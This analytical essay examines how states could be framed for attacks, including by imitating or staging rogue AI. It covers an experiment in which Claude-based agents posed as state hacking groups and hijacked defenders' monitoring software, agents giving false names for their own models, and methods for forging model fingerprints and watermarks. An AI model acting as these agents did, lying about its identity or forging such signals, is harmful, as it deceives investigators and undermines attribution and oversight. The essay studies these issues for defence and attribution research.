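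Under each identity, the agent attacked two practice networks. It attacked each network once against a defending agent that also ran on Claude and once against a defending agent that ran on a much smaller model, for 20 runs in all. In each run, the defender had half an hour to prepare before the attack, which lasted about five and a half hours.

The first network imitated the offices of a technology company. The attackers won all ten runs there, taking over between 2 and 12 of about 20 machines. The second came from a military training exercise and modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders repelled or stalled all ten attacks there, although in one run the attacker captured two machines after the defender's session had ended. The layout of the networks seems to have decided the results, since an intruder could move easily between the office machines, while internal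 barriers divided the other network.

For the ten successful attacks, Balassone and colleagues listed the techniques the agents used under each identity and counted how many appear in the catalogue's profile of the real group.

| Identity | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Russia) | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 (Russia) | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 (China) | 42 | 27 | 64% |
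| APT44, or Unit 74455 (Russia) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 38 | 21 | 55% |

A score of 80% means that about four-fifths of the techniques the agent used are on a list of techniques the real group has used. It doesn't measure how often the agent would fool an investigator. An agent that used only three techniques, all on the list, would score 100%.

The score also doesn't account for what the agent failed to do. According to Balassone and colleagues, none of the agents got in through deceptive emails, used malicious software of its own, encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled or covered its tracks. A real investigator would expect to find at least some of these techniques in an attack by such groups.

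The experiment did not include an agent with no assigned identity, so its results don't show how much the instructions affected the scores. The lists in the paper's appendix suggest that such an agent would score fairly well. More than a dozen techniques appear in the lists for all five groups, including ordinary steps such as logging in with a real account, looking through files and running commands with Windows' own tools. An agent that used forty techniques, including twelve of these, would score at least 30% against every group without imitating any of them. It would probably score higher, since many other techniques appear in several of the lists.

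An agent without an identity might have scored 55% against Lazarus, which would mean the instructions to act as Lazarus added nothing, or 25%, which would mean they more than doubled the match.

There is some evidence that the instructions changed the agents' behaviour. Balassone and colleagues report that in the later stages of an attack, the agents stole or reused login data in ways typical of their assigned groups. In a preliminary test with different agent software, they found that agents behaved distinctively for two of the five groups. But their tables weaken the first finding, because the method they treat as typical of APT28 also appears in runs for at least three other groups.

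The defending agents had to protect the networks, but nobody in the experiment had to name the attacker. The model that carried out the attacks also reported which techniques it had used, and a human supervisor checked its reports. The attacking agents' instructions came from the same catalogue used to score them, so the score partly measures how well they followed instructions. A direct test would give experienced investigators traces of genuine intrusions and of imitations, and count how often they blamed the wrong group.

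Balassone and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how good the imitations were. They write in the abstract that the agents could be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups", but in the discussion that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and that the imitation is "too generic". Either kind of imitation would make investigators' work harder, but only a convincing one would help a catalyst. If all AI attacks look alike, the traces give a struck state no reason to blame the framed state in particular.

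One habit the agents shared might expose an impostor. In eight of the ten successful runs, they took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other machines. They did this under all five identities, though none of the groups' profiles include it. Balassone and colleagues see it as another reason defenders could not tell the groups apart. But if an attack otherwise resembles Lazarus, investigators should be suspicious when it includes a technique that is common among AI agents and that Lazarus is not known to use.

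Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators think an attack in the style of Lazarus has a 20% chance of being an AI imitation. They know that the habit appears in 80% of such imitations and 5% of real Lazarus attacks. If they find the habit in this attack, the chance of an imitation rises to 80%. If Lazarus itself began using the same agents for half of its attacks, finding the habit would raise the chance only to 32%.

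The habit may not be specific to AI agents. The monitoring software on the office network still had its default passwords, so a human intruder might have done the same. The experiment used one attacking model and one office network, so it cannot separate the model's habits from the opportunities the network offered.

Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells AI security tools and made the smaller defending model. Another works for the company that supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests. A firm that sells AI defences gains if customers believe that older methods no longer work. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the experiment left out the comparison that could best have tested that belief.

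The runs show that a widely available model, given a few pages of instructions, can break into a weakly protected network using techniques that a catalogue associates with a state. They do not show that tradecraft is no longer useful for attribution, because analysts in the Olympic and Turla cases already distrusted broad similarities and relied on finer details, such as start-up code or an unusual disguise. The agents did not try to imitate such details. Better models might, and more capable ones have appeared since Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026.

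### Imitating a state's AI

A catalyst would have less to copy if it imitated a state's military AI instead of Lazarus. Lazarus has left files on victims' computers for years, and security companies have described them publicly. A navy's fleet software may never have attacked anyone, so there may be no public record of how it behaves in an attack. Investigators would also have little to compare the traces with. Kaspersky could check the forged record against real Lazarus files, but a state that was attacked might have no genuine sample of the framed state's software, and the framed state would be reluctant to provide one during a dispute.

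Some of the arguments that cleared North Korea would not help a state whose AI is under suspicion. Kaspersky could argue that Lazarus did not use careless passwords and that Pyongyang had no motive, but such arguments do not rule out a malfunction. Investigators could still look for traces that contradict one another. For example, a malfunction at sea could explain why the boats ignored a signal to turn back, but it would not explain why the remains of their control software listed tools that could not have built it.

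Theft would be harder to detect than forgery. Turla stole the Iranians' tools, but its own operators' habits gave it away. An AI system's habits are largely in the software, so a thief who copied the whole system would copy those too. If the neighbouring country stole the framed state's fleet software and ran it on its own boats, the software would make the same choices and mistakes. Investigators would need evidence from outside the wreckage to tell the copy from the original. This would be difficult to carry out, because the thief would need the complete system, hardware that could run it and enough knowledge to make it attack the chosen target.

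A catalyst that could not steal the framed state's AI might instruct another AI model to imitate it. That model could leave its own patterns in the traces, as Claude seems to have done under all five identities. Those patterns would expose the catalyst only if the framed state's AI did not share them.

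## What have copied drones shown about framing a state by physical attack?

The harbour attack depends on boats that look like another navy's. Since February 2026, the United States and Iran have fought each other with drones that look almost the same, and Iran has twice claimed that somebody used such drones to frame it.

Iran's Shahed-136 is a cheap drone with a triangular wing that explodes on its target. The American military took one apart and built its own version, called LUCAS (Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System). An American official told TWZ, a military news site, that LUCAS "pretty much follows the Shahed design". Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) reports that American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran answered with Shaheds, some of which hit the headquarters of the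 US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.

Since then, a witness who films a triangular drone over the Gulf can't tell from its outline who sent it. The outline was already ambiguous, because Iran's allies fly Shaheds too and Russia launches drones that The Kyiv Independent describes as based on Iranian designs. But those users were Iran's friends, and with LUCAS, an enemy that might benefit if Iran looked guilty also had drones of that shape.

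A copied drone's internal parts could still reveal who built it. The EurAsian Times (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, as saying that the US captured an Iranian drone and "pulled the guts out" before making its own. If that is accurate, a crashed LUCAS would leave American electronics on the ground. An attacker who wanted to fool investigators as well as witnesses would have to refit the drone with Iranian parts or launch a captured original.

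The Americans also announced that they had copied the drone, which a catalyst would never do. In the harbour case, for example, the neighbour needs everyone to believe that only one navy has such boats.

### Iran's claim of 15 March

Two weeks into the war, Iran's joint military command accused "the enemy", its usual term for the United States and Israel, of attacking neighbouring countries with LUCAS drones and blaming Tehran. According to Koha's *Iran: US and Israel are using copies of our drones to attack neighboring countries*, the statement listed attacks on "insignificant targets" in Turkey, Iraq and Kuwait but included no evidence. New Kerala's *Iran Accuses US, Israel of False-Flag Drone Attacks Using Copied Tech* (2026) describes the alleged aim as sabotaging Iran's regional partnerships.

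The command did argue that Iran issues an official statement whenever it carries out a strike, as The Express Tribune's *Iran alerts region to US-Israel 'deceptive, satanic' drone plot to frame Tehran* (2026) reports. It also cited foreign confirmations that some of the strikes had not come from Iran. Those confirmations don't show that anyone staged the strikes, because a militia allied with Iran could have launched genuine Shaheds from Iraq.

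Iran's claim was at least easy to test. If LUCAS drones had hit Turkey, Kuwait or Iraq, the wreckage would have contained American parts, and any of those governments could have made them public. Their silence would not disprove the claim, since Kuwait and Turkey are American allies and might not want to embarrass the United States.

Meanwhile, Iran really was attacking its neighbours. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, counted 39 drones that the United Arab Emirates intercepted on 11 March. That day, two Iranian drones struck near Dubai's international airport and, according to local media, injured four workers.

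Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran launched 500 drones at the region and someone else added five fakes. A government that blamed Iran for every drone would be right 99% of the time and would have little reason to examine any one wreck closely. The fakes would be well hidden, but adding five attacks to 500 would gain the forger little. A fake would matter much more in a country still outside the war. Of the three on Iran's list, Turkey was therefore the most serious, because its NATO allies might come to its aid.

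Even if the claim were true, the attacks would not have been catalytic in the narrow sense, because the United States and Israel were already fighting Iran. They would have been using the attacks to recruit allies, as Germany may have done at Kassa in 1941.

The US Army has since investigated a different strike in Kuwait, which killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba on 1 March. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that investigators blamed an Iranian jet-powered Shahed. The story, which appeared on 1 December, relies on an unnamed official, and the Army had not yet published its findings. The Shahed-136 and LUCAS both have propellers, so jet wreckage would rule out an ordinary LUCAS. It would not rule out a Russian drone, since Russia uses similar jets.

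Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, did not dispute the result. The summary of its article *US defenses failed to spot Iranian drone that killed six troops* (2026) says the investigation "confirms" that an Iranian drone killed the six troops.

The inquiry took nine months, but that is weak evidence of how long attribution takes, because nobody seriously doubted who had attacked and the Pentagon said it wanted to brief the families before releasing details. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reported that the Army was expected to conclude that the drone had evaded every detection system at the site. If it did, the base's own sensors could not have shown where it came from, which is more relevant to a staged attack than the length of the inquiry.

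### The attack in Kuwait on 26 November

The clearest test came eight months later, on 26 November, when several drones attacked Kuwaiti military installations at about two in the afternoon, according to a statement in The New Indian Express's *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026). One target was an air-defence surveillance station. The attack killed two Italian technicians who worked there for the Italian arm of Rheinmetall, a German defence company, and injured a Kuwaiti army captain and a Pakistani man. The Algemeiner's *Two Italians Killed in Iranian Drone Attack in Kuwait, Italy Says* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, calls it the second reported Iranian attack on Kuwait that month.

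Kuwait blamed Iran the same day. Its foreign ministry condemned "heinous Iranian aggression" and reserved the right to defend the country under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, as quoted in IANS's *'False flag operation': Iran denies involvement in Kuwait drone attack* (2026).

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, phoned his Kuwaiti and Italian counterparts that day. According to Xinhua's *Iran has no involvement in Kuwait drone attack, ready for joint investigation* (2026), he expressed regret for the deaths, denied any Iranian role and offered to investigate jointly with both countries. He also called the attack suspicious and suggested it might be a "precooked recipe for war", in the words of Free Press Journal's *'Precooked Recipe For War': Iran Denies Involvement In Kuwait Drone Attack* (2026), which is close to a description of a catalytic attack.

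The next day, Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, announced the only forensic finding so far, which was Kuwaiti investigators' conclusion that the drone was made in Iran. bdnews24.com's *Italy says drone that killed two Italians in Kuwait was made in Iran* (2026) reports that Tajani also relayed Iran's claim that nobody had launched it from Iranian territory, and noted that Iran's allies have such drones too. Saudi Arabia and Syria were less cautious and blamed Iran. Italian prosecutors opened their own inquiry, according to il Giornale's *Kuwait, Tajani accusa l'Iran. La procura apre un'inchiesta* (2026).

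Iranians then began to suggest that Ukraine was responsible. 24 Канал's *Загинули двоє італійців* (2026), a Ukrainian report, quotes Mohammad Marandi, a former adviser to Iran's negotiators, as saying that Ukraine had probably staged the attack to show Donald Trump what it could do. This motive is hard to follow, since an attack that everyone blamed on Iran would not have shown Trump what Ukraine could do. On 30 November, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called the attack a false flag and raised the possibility of Ukrainian involvement. He spoke of attempts to connect the war in Ukraine to other parts of the world and complained that Iran's accusers had presented no evidence.

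Kyiv denied it the same day. ForUA's *Україна категорично відкинула звинувачення Ірану щодо атаки на Кувейт* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian foreign ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said Iran demands proof from its accusers but offers none against Ukraine. He suggested that Iran itself might be looking for a pretext for a false-flag provocation. Within four days of the attack, the two governments had each hinted that the other used false flags, and neither had published evidence.

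### What investigators can learn from a drone

To hold a state responsible for a drone attack, investigators have to connect the drone's design to a factory, the factory to a launch site and the launch to someone's order, but the drone's shape helps only with the first step.

| Evidence | What it can show | What reports of the November attack gave |
|---|---|---|
| Components and materials | Which country or factory built the drone | Kuwait's conclusion that it was made in Iran, but no list or pictures of parts |
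| Serial numbers | The production batch, and sometimes the customer | None |
| Explosives | Whether the warhead matches ones recovered earlier | No analysis |
| Guidance data | The programmed target and route, if the memory survives | None |
| Tracked flight path | The direction of approach and perhaps the launch site | Kuwait detected the drones in its airspace, but released no track |

Investigators can tell close copies apart by their components. In 2023, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined wreckage in Ukraine and concluded that Russia had begun building its own version of the Shahed-136. It looked the same from the outside, but its airframe was made of a different material and some of its electronics were Russian. A single part can mislead, however. Iranian-built Shaheds contain many commercial chips from American and European companies, so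 an American chip in the wreckage would not prove that the drone was an American LUCAS.

A weapon's flight path can be better evidence of who launched it than its wreckage. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil sites, Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports, claimed the attack. United Nations investigators did not believe them, because the weapons had approached from the north and probably could not have flown that far from Houthi territory. Iran denied involvement. The Houthis' claim worked like a false flag in reverse, because an ally volunteered to take the blame rather than being framed.

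Even a drone's flight path may not show who sent it, because the drone can fly a detour, or a ship or truck can carry it to a launch point in another country before anyone starts tracking it.

If Kuwait's finding is right, the drone was neither a LUCAS nor one of the Russian-built drones whose wrecks Ukraine has in large numbers. That rules out the most convenient sources for a forger. The remaining suspects are Iran, an armed group that Iran supplied, and someone with a captured Iranian original. Like the tools Turla stole, a captured original would contain nothing false for investigators to find.

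On the public evidence, Iran or one of its allies is by far the most likely culprit. The two sides had exchanged strikes that month, and no one has shown that a third party had both an Iranian drone and a place to launch it. But Iranian manufacture doesn't show whether Iran or an ally was responsible, which could determine whom Kuwait has a right to retaliate against. Kuwait may have evidence it hasn't published, since releasing radar tracks would reveal what its air defences can detect, and the attackers had just hit one of its surveillance stations.

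### A ready excuse

LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, gives some cover to a third party trying to provoke a conflict, but so far its clearest effect has been to give Iran an argument for denying attacks. Before February 2026, if Iran wanted to disown a Shahed, it had to explain how anyone but its allies could have sent one. In March it could point to a copy that American officials had boasted about.

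A accused state's claim that it was framed, like a plain denial, hardly changes the odds that it was. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators give a strike a 10% chance of having been staged. If a framed state would always make the claim and a guilty one would make it 80% of the time, the claim raises that chance only to 12%.

An offer to investigate jointly is stronger evidence of framing if it would harm a guilty state more than an innocent one. If 60% of framed states and 30% of guilty ones would make a general offer, some of the guilty because they expect a refusal, then such an offer raises the chance that the attack was staged from 12% to 22%. If the accused state instead offered to open its own launch records, and half of framed states but only 5% of guilty ones would do so, the chance would rise to 58%.

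Iran seems to have risked little by offering a joint investigation. Xinhua reported that the investigation would examine the incident and identify its origin, but did not mention Iran's own records. Kuwait and Italy could still have learned something by accepting, even if only from what Iran refused to show them.

The best argument for Iran's denial is that Iran had openly claimed other strikes. Earlier in November, after the United States struck the Iranian island of Qeshm, Iran said it had targeted American drone and missile sites in Kuwait. Having admitted to that, it had less reason to lie about another attack there. But Iran presents American targets as legitimate, and a strike on a Kuwaiti station that killed two Italians is much harder to defend. Iran would have the same record of admissions if it claimed only the strikes it could defend.

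Repeated claims of being framed also make a state less credible. A framed state needs others to take its first protest seriously, but Iran had already made an unsupported protest in March before it protested again in November. If somebody did stage the attack in Kuwait, Iran's earlier claim made the truth harder to believe.

### If the drones had been autonomous

Nobody alleged a rogue AI in any of these cases. Kuwait accused Iran of aggression, and Iran accused its enemies of deception. A claim of rogue AI would be hard to make about a basic Shahed-136, because it flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. A fault or a jammed satellite signal can send it off course, but it does not choose a target such as a surveillance station on its own.

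If the drones had selected their own targets, proof that they were launched from Iran would not have shown that Iran ordered an attack on Kuwait. Iran might have sent them to find American radars, and they might have misidentified a Kuwaiti station as one. Iran could then have admitted the launch but denied ordering an attack on Kuwait. That position would have been much stronger than Araghchi's. According to Tajani, Araghchi told him the drone was "absolutely not launched by Iranian armed forces". A single radar track back to an Iranian base would disprove that denial, but would be consistent with a claim that the drone had malfunctioned.

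The number of drones would also be weaker evidence of a deliberate attack if they were autonomous. When several ordinary drones hit military installations on one afternoon, a fault is an unlikely explanation, because each would have to go astray separately and happen to reach somewhere important. Autonomous drones that run the same software can all go astray because of a single fault.

Investigators would also need different evidence from the wreckage. Target coordinates in a drone's memory are good evidence that someone chose the target. An autonomous drone might instead hold camera images, a list of permitted targets and a record of how the software classified the images. To tell whether the software made a mistake or someone ordered the strike, investigators would need to run the same version of the software on the same images. They would probably have to get the software from the accused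 state, so a joint investigation limited to debris in Kuwait would not be enough.

A forger could exploit this gap with a copied airframe and very little software. If the explosion destroyed the drone's memory, the attacked state would have the remains of an Iranian-looking drone but no record of why it had hit a target that made no sense.

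## Which signatures would be hardest to fake?

A signature is hard to fake if it requires something that only the framed state has, or if producing it takes an impostor far more money or time than it takes the framed state. A boat's hull is easy to fake because a neighbouring country needs only photographs and a shipyard, and pays about as much per hull as the framed navy did. A valid order from the framed navy's headquarters is much harder to fake. The navy can issue one in seconds, while an outsider might spend years getting hold of the keys, which would stop working once the navy changed them.

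A missing trace is weaker evidence if the real attacker could have avoided leaving it, as a navy can by sending boats without its credentials. A missing radar track is stronger evidence, because a navy can't easily stop other people's radars from detecting its boats as they leave.

The ranking below is a judgement, and adjacent rows could swap places in a particular case.

| Evidence, weakest first | Reason for its place | What would defeat it |
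|---|---|---|
| Language and code style | Planting it costs almost nothing | False timestamps, foreign words or another group's coding habits |
| Published tradecraft | Anyone can read the descriptions | An AI agent that follows them |
| Equipment type | A copy takes a factory but no secret | Copying, buying or capturing the equipment |
| Network infrastructure | The attacker must control particular machines | Renting servers in the framed state or breaking into its own |
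| An AI model's behaviour | Habits are hard to imitate without knowing how investigators will test them | Training an imitation or stealing the model |
| Command credentials | They are secret, and their owner can change them | A theft that the owner has not noticed |
| Attestation | The key never leaves the hardware | Hijacking a genuine boat or corrupting the chip or its maker |
| A launch point tracked by several independent sensors | A forger must deceive instruments with different owners at the same moment | Launching from the framed state's own waters |
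| Intelligence from inside the framed state's networks | It can show what headquarters ordered and what the machines reported | Planted records, a double agent or orders given outside the network |

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2019), explains on its blog that files automatically pick up timestamps, folder names and settings from the computer used to make them. These can reveal the author's native language or user name, but they are good evidence only if the author overlooked them. IT Security Guru's *Threat actors master 'False Flags' tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2018) reports two Kaspersky researchers' finding that attackers plant false timestamps and language clues.

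Published tradecraft is only slightly harder to fake, because the agents that Balassone and colleagues tested could follow a public catalogue of techniques. Network evidence takes more work, but an attacker can make the activity seem to come from the country it wants to frame, or reuse malware that investigators associate with someone else, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank.

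Several weak clues add up to strong evidence only if forging one doesn't help to forge the others. If a catalyst had a one-in-two chance of faking each of five unrelated clues, it would manage all five only one time in 32. But if one stolen archive contained everything it needed for all five, its chance would still be one in two. Turla got material for several kinds of clue at once when it stole passwords, tools and lists of victims from the Iranian hackers. Similarly, if three radars feed one shared display, anyone who can hack the display can fake the readings from all three.

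### Recognising an AI model

An attack staged to look like a rogue AI works only if investigators believe that a particular AI was in control, so their ability to tell models apart matters. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a model's fingerprint as an identifiable signature that distinguishes it from other models. A fingerprint usually comes from the model's own characteristics, such as its behaviour, whereas a watermark is a signal that somebody deliberately adds.

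Investigators who can run the model can test how it responds to chosen prompts. One system, LLMmap, sends eight questions and compares the answers with those of known models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts that reveal which of two words or word fragments a model tends to choose. Models keep many of these tendencies after further training, so the prompts can show which base model a suspect model descends from. In a test with five base models and about 700 suspects, the method recognised most descendants and made almost no false matches. *AgentTrace* (2026) gives AI agents tools that accept only strictly formatted input, then uses the agents' attempts to recover from the resulting errors to help identify their models.

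A match with a base model may be weak evidence of who launched an attack. If the framed navy built its fleet software on a model that anyone can download, the catalyst could have built on the same one.

After an attack, investigators may have only the traces it left behind. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Trace, that used the commands hacking agents typed to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions. But the test covered a single scenario, and Trace had only seven models to choose from.

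Pasquini and colleagues ran a harder test with 15 models and seven kinds of hacking task. They built fake computer services baited with passwords and keys. To get them, an attacking agent had to name its model and write short documents, such as a log entry for planned maintenance. The researchers' software counted the runs of two to five letters in each text and looked for the known model with the most similar pattern.

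The software identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs when it used both the declared names and the writing, and in 36% to 54% when it used the writing alone. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. Across all the tests of writing, the software recognised Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

The high combined score therefore depends mostly on agents identifying themselves correctly, which they often failed to do even when nobody had told them to lie. In about a third of runs the agent gave at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models identified themselves at some point as an old version of Claude. One agent running on Grok gave 41 different names in a single attack. Pasquini and colleagues discarded the names that agents often give falsely and accepted the first plausible one left. An investigator who accepted the names in the logs without this filtering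 could blame the wrong company even if nobody had tried to frame it.

They then told six models to use a false name. Accuracy in identifying the models fell from 95% to 8% when based on declared names, but only from 81% to 77% when based on writing. They suggest accepting a declared name only if it belongs to a model whose writing is on file, and otherwise relying on the writing.

This works against the models that lied in the experiment, because all three false names belonged to models outside the files. It would fail against a catalyst, which would give the name of the model it wanted to frame. Investigators would probably have that model on file and accept the lie. It would be safer to treat any mismatch between the name and the writing as a warning. The experiment also tested only whether models could hide their identity, not whether they could write like a particular other model.

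The harness, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools, can leave traces too. Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. In one of their tests, a fake service delayed its answer for 150 seconds and recorded whether and when the harness timed out. A navy's control software would have quirks like this whichever model it ran, but a catalyst that knew about them might need to change only a few settings to imitate them.

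Boats don't write maintenance logs, so investigators would have to work from courses, speeds and choices of target. Actions can also identify a model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses the actions that a website records during a visit to identify AI agents that browse the web, and it also covers agents that the investigator has never seen before. A program that must choose from a list of known agents will name one of them even when the real agent isn't listed, so it needs the option of answering "unknown". For fleet software that has never fought, "unknown" may be the only justified answer, unless the struck state has recorded the framed navy's exercises.

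### Forging a fingerprint

The best evidence on imitation comes from research into commercial fraud. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied a company that charges for a strong model but secretly provides a weaker one, tuned to pass its customers' tests. They tried to fool three kinds of fingerprint test.

| Test | Weak model passes, untuned | Weak model passes, tuned to imitate | Genuine strong model passes |
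|---|---|---|---|
| *Both models from the same family* | | | |
| Answers to set questions (LLMmap) | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Style of ordinary answers | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Statistical comparison of many answers | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |
| *Models from different families* | | | |
| Answers to set questions (LLMmap) | 0% | 0–6% | 80–97% |
| Style of ordinary answers | about 1% | 95–97% | 99–100% |
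| Statistical comparison of many answers | 0% | 7–33% | 87–97% |

When the imitation and its target came from the same model family, the imitation passed LLMmap's questions about as often as the genuine model did. When they came from different families, it almost always failed those questions but nearly always passed the style test. An investigator who relied on the style test alone could therefore miss nearly all the cross-family imitations, most of which LLMmap would catch.

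Zhang and colleagues also proved that a weak model can't imitate a stronger one perfectly with cheap tuning. Models process information by multiplying it by large grids of numbers, called matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. For one matrix of rank *k*₁ in the strong model and a corresponding one of rank *k*₂ in the weak model, a forger who adds an adjustment of rank *r* is left with a total squared error of at least

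(*k*₁ − *k*₂ − *r*) × *s*²,

where *s* is the smallest non-zero singular value of the difference between the two original matrices, roughly the least they differ in any direction where they differ at all. If the ranks are 100 and 60 and the adjustment has rank 8, the error is at least 32*s*². An examiner who could look in every direction would find it. But a test that looks in eight directions or fewer may miss it entirely, because the forger can use the whole adjustment to correct those eight.

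The forger in these experiments knew how the test worked and what kinds of question to expect. A state that had been attacked could make forgery harder by choosing its tests after the attack and keeping them secret. It could also test the AI's ability. In one case, the tuned model solved 9% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, while the model it was imitating solved 50%. That check would help only if the framed state's AI were the better one, since a catalyst with a stronger model could make that model perform badly on purpose. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have, so the results are weak evidence of how well someone could imitate those.

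Watermarks should be harder to fake because they depend on a secret key, but forgers can do without the key if they collect enough watermarked text to learn the pattern. In a common design, the key determines which part of its vocabulary the model slightly favors at each step. A detector with the same key checks whether the text draws on those parts more often than chance would explain.

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, trained a small model on watermarked text, measured how the training had shifted its word choices, and applied the same shift when generating new text. They tested the method on SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, with the detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary texts. The detector accepted 84% to 89% of the forged creative writing, compared with 97% to 98% of creative writing with the genuine watermark. On book reports it accepted only 6% to 13%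 of the forgeries, about the same as for text with no watermark.

According to *MarkSec* (2026), forgers usually have to work out a watermark's rules first. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, skipped that step by training a small model on 100 pairs of texts, each an original and a watermarked paraphrase. After about an hour and a half of training on four graphics processors, the model forged one type of watermark 62% of the time, while an earlier method trained on 10,000 pairs succeeded about 6% of the time. A navy has little reason to watermark its boats' decisions, but a catalyst could use the same technique to make a forged report look like the output of an AI model that the framed state's officials use.

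Claims of ownership can also be false. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could design a fingerprint that other people's independently trained models match, register it, and then claim those models as its own. A struck state that wanted to blame its rival could similarly rig a "reference fingerprint" for the rival's fleet AI. The rival could also cheat by handing over a different model for comparison. A match is much more convincing if a neutral body received the reference sample before the attack.

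### Stolen weights and keys that stay in the hardware

A stolen copy of the framed state's model would behave just like the original, so asking it more questions would not reveal the theft. Inspecting its weights would not help either. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes fingerprinting methods that analyse a model's parameters directly, but they require access to those parameters. Even if investigators recovered the weights from the wreckage and the framed state supplied its own for comparison, the two would match exactly, making the framed state look guilty.

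Behaviour can at best identify the model, but hardware can help identify the machine it ran on. A secure chip can create a secret key that never leaves it. When a boat starts up or receives an order, the chip uses the key to sign a record of the software and the order. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the framed navy had given its public keys to a neutral body in advance, a thief who copied the entire fleet AI could run it but could not produce a valid signature. The keys that Turla stole gave no such protection, because they were ordinary data that an intruder could copy. An and colleagues showed that a watermark no longer proves which model wrote a text, and they call for "cryptographic model-binding" in commercial AI.

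A signed record could also help distinguish an ordered strike from one by a rogue AI because, unlike the software's other fingerprints, it could show whether headquarters sent an order to attack.

Attestation also has weaknesses. A catalyst could capture a genuine boat and use its chip, exploit a flaw in the chip's design, or bribe someone at the factory to register extra keys. It could also hijack a boat in service, whose chip would then sign an accurate record of an attack the framed state never wanted. All of these are harder than copying a file, but a capable intelligence service might manage one of them.

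### Matching a fault that outsiders cannot see

The cause of a real malfunction leaves traces far from the harbour. If a bad update made twenty boats attack, other boats with the same update would have the same fault, and engineers may have seen milder versions of it in exercises. The fleet would also be missing twenty boats. A catalyst has to make its attack fit all these facts, but it can see very few of them.

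The catalyst may find it hardest to fake a gap in the framed navy's inventory. If the navy has sixty boats and can show an inspector all sixty, the wreckage almost certainly came from somewhere else, unless the navy had secretly built more. Copying a serial number onto a fake hull would make the forgery easier to expose if the real boat with that number were still at its berth. The catalyst could steal boats, or it could strike in a week when many were at sea and out of contact, but to time the strike it would have to know the navy's schedule.

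The attacker would also need to know how the navy's boats usually fail. If the navy's records showed that the boats sometimes ignored recall signals in heavy rain, a staged failure on a dry night would look wrong to its engineers, though probably to nobody else. An attacker who had stolen the maintenance reports could avoid this mistake by choosing a rainy night.

The framed navy can test its remaining boats for the supposed fault. In 100 simulated runs, engineers would have only a 0.6% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run in twenty, but a 90% chance of missing one that appears in one run in a thousand. They would also need to know what the lost boats' sensors had detected, and that record may have burned with the boats.

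If software survives in the wreckage, the attacked state can experiment on it too. Lohn suggests that people who capture an attacking AI may be able to work out its intent by examining it, and that this may work better after an attack than as a warning of one. But he points out that if the AI's owner can update it quickly, the captured copy may reveal little about what the people behind it intend.

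The framed state's government might learn from such checks within days that none of its boats had gone rogue, but it would have a strong reason to say so even if one had.

### Evidence that a government cannot show

The struck state may have excellent evidence of its own, such as reports from spies inside the framed state's fleet network who can read the orders and the boats' positions. If the struck state published this evidence, the framed state would learn which network the spies had entered and could shut them out. Even privately telling the framed state "we know it wasn't you" might reveal as much.

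Governments do sometimes reveal their intelligence capabilities to prove an accusation. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Moscow at first denied it. Five days later, the United States played recordings of the pilot's radio messages at the United Nations, which showed Moscow what Japanese listening posts could hear. The Soviet government admitted the shooting the same day. The following week, the Americans had to correct their transcript to include the pilot's report that he had fired his cannon before launching the missiles, which bore on Moscow's claim that he had fired warning shots. Even a genuine recording can mislead if one side selects and transcribes it.

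More often, governments keep their best evidence to themselves. When the FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 for hacking the film studio Sony Pictures, many security researchers thought the published evidence was weak. A month later, *The New York Times* reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years. The think tank ORF America (2023) describes public attribution as a strategic choice and notes that states often decide against it.

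The amount of evidence needed also depends on who will use it. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin argues that attribution means different things depending on what a decision-maker needs. After the attack on the harbour, a naval commander needs to know which boats might attack next, while the prime minister needs to know whether a government gave the order. An ally that has promised help may want proof it can show its own parliament.

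A forger can exploit these differences. According to The Cipher Brief, hackers who use false flags may want the public to doubt any attribution, so that the victim's government lacks the political support to respond. They are not necessarily trying to fool intelligence services, which can see more than the technical traces. A catalyst wants the public to support a response, but could exploit the same gap between what the public and the intelligence services can see. Everyone can see film of wreckage with the rival's markings, but the intercepted orders that would clear the rival are secret. The struck state's leaders might know that the rival was innocent but be unable to tell the public how they knew.

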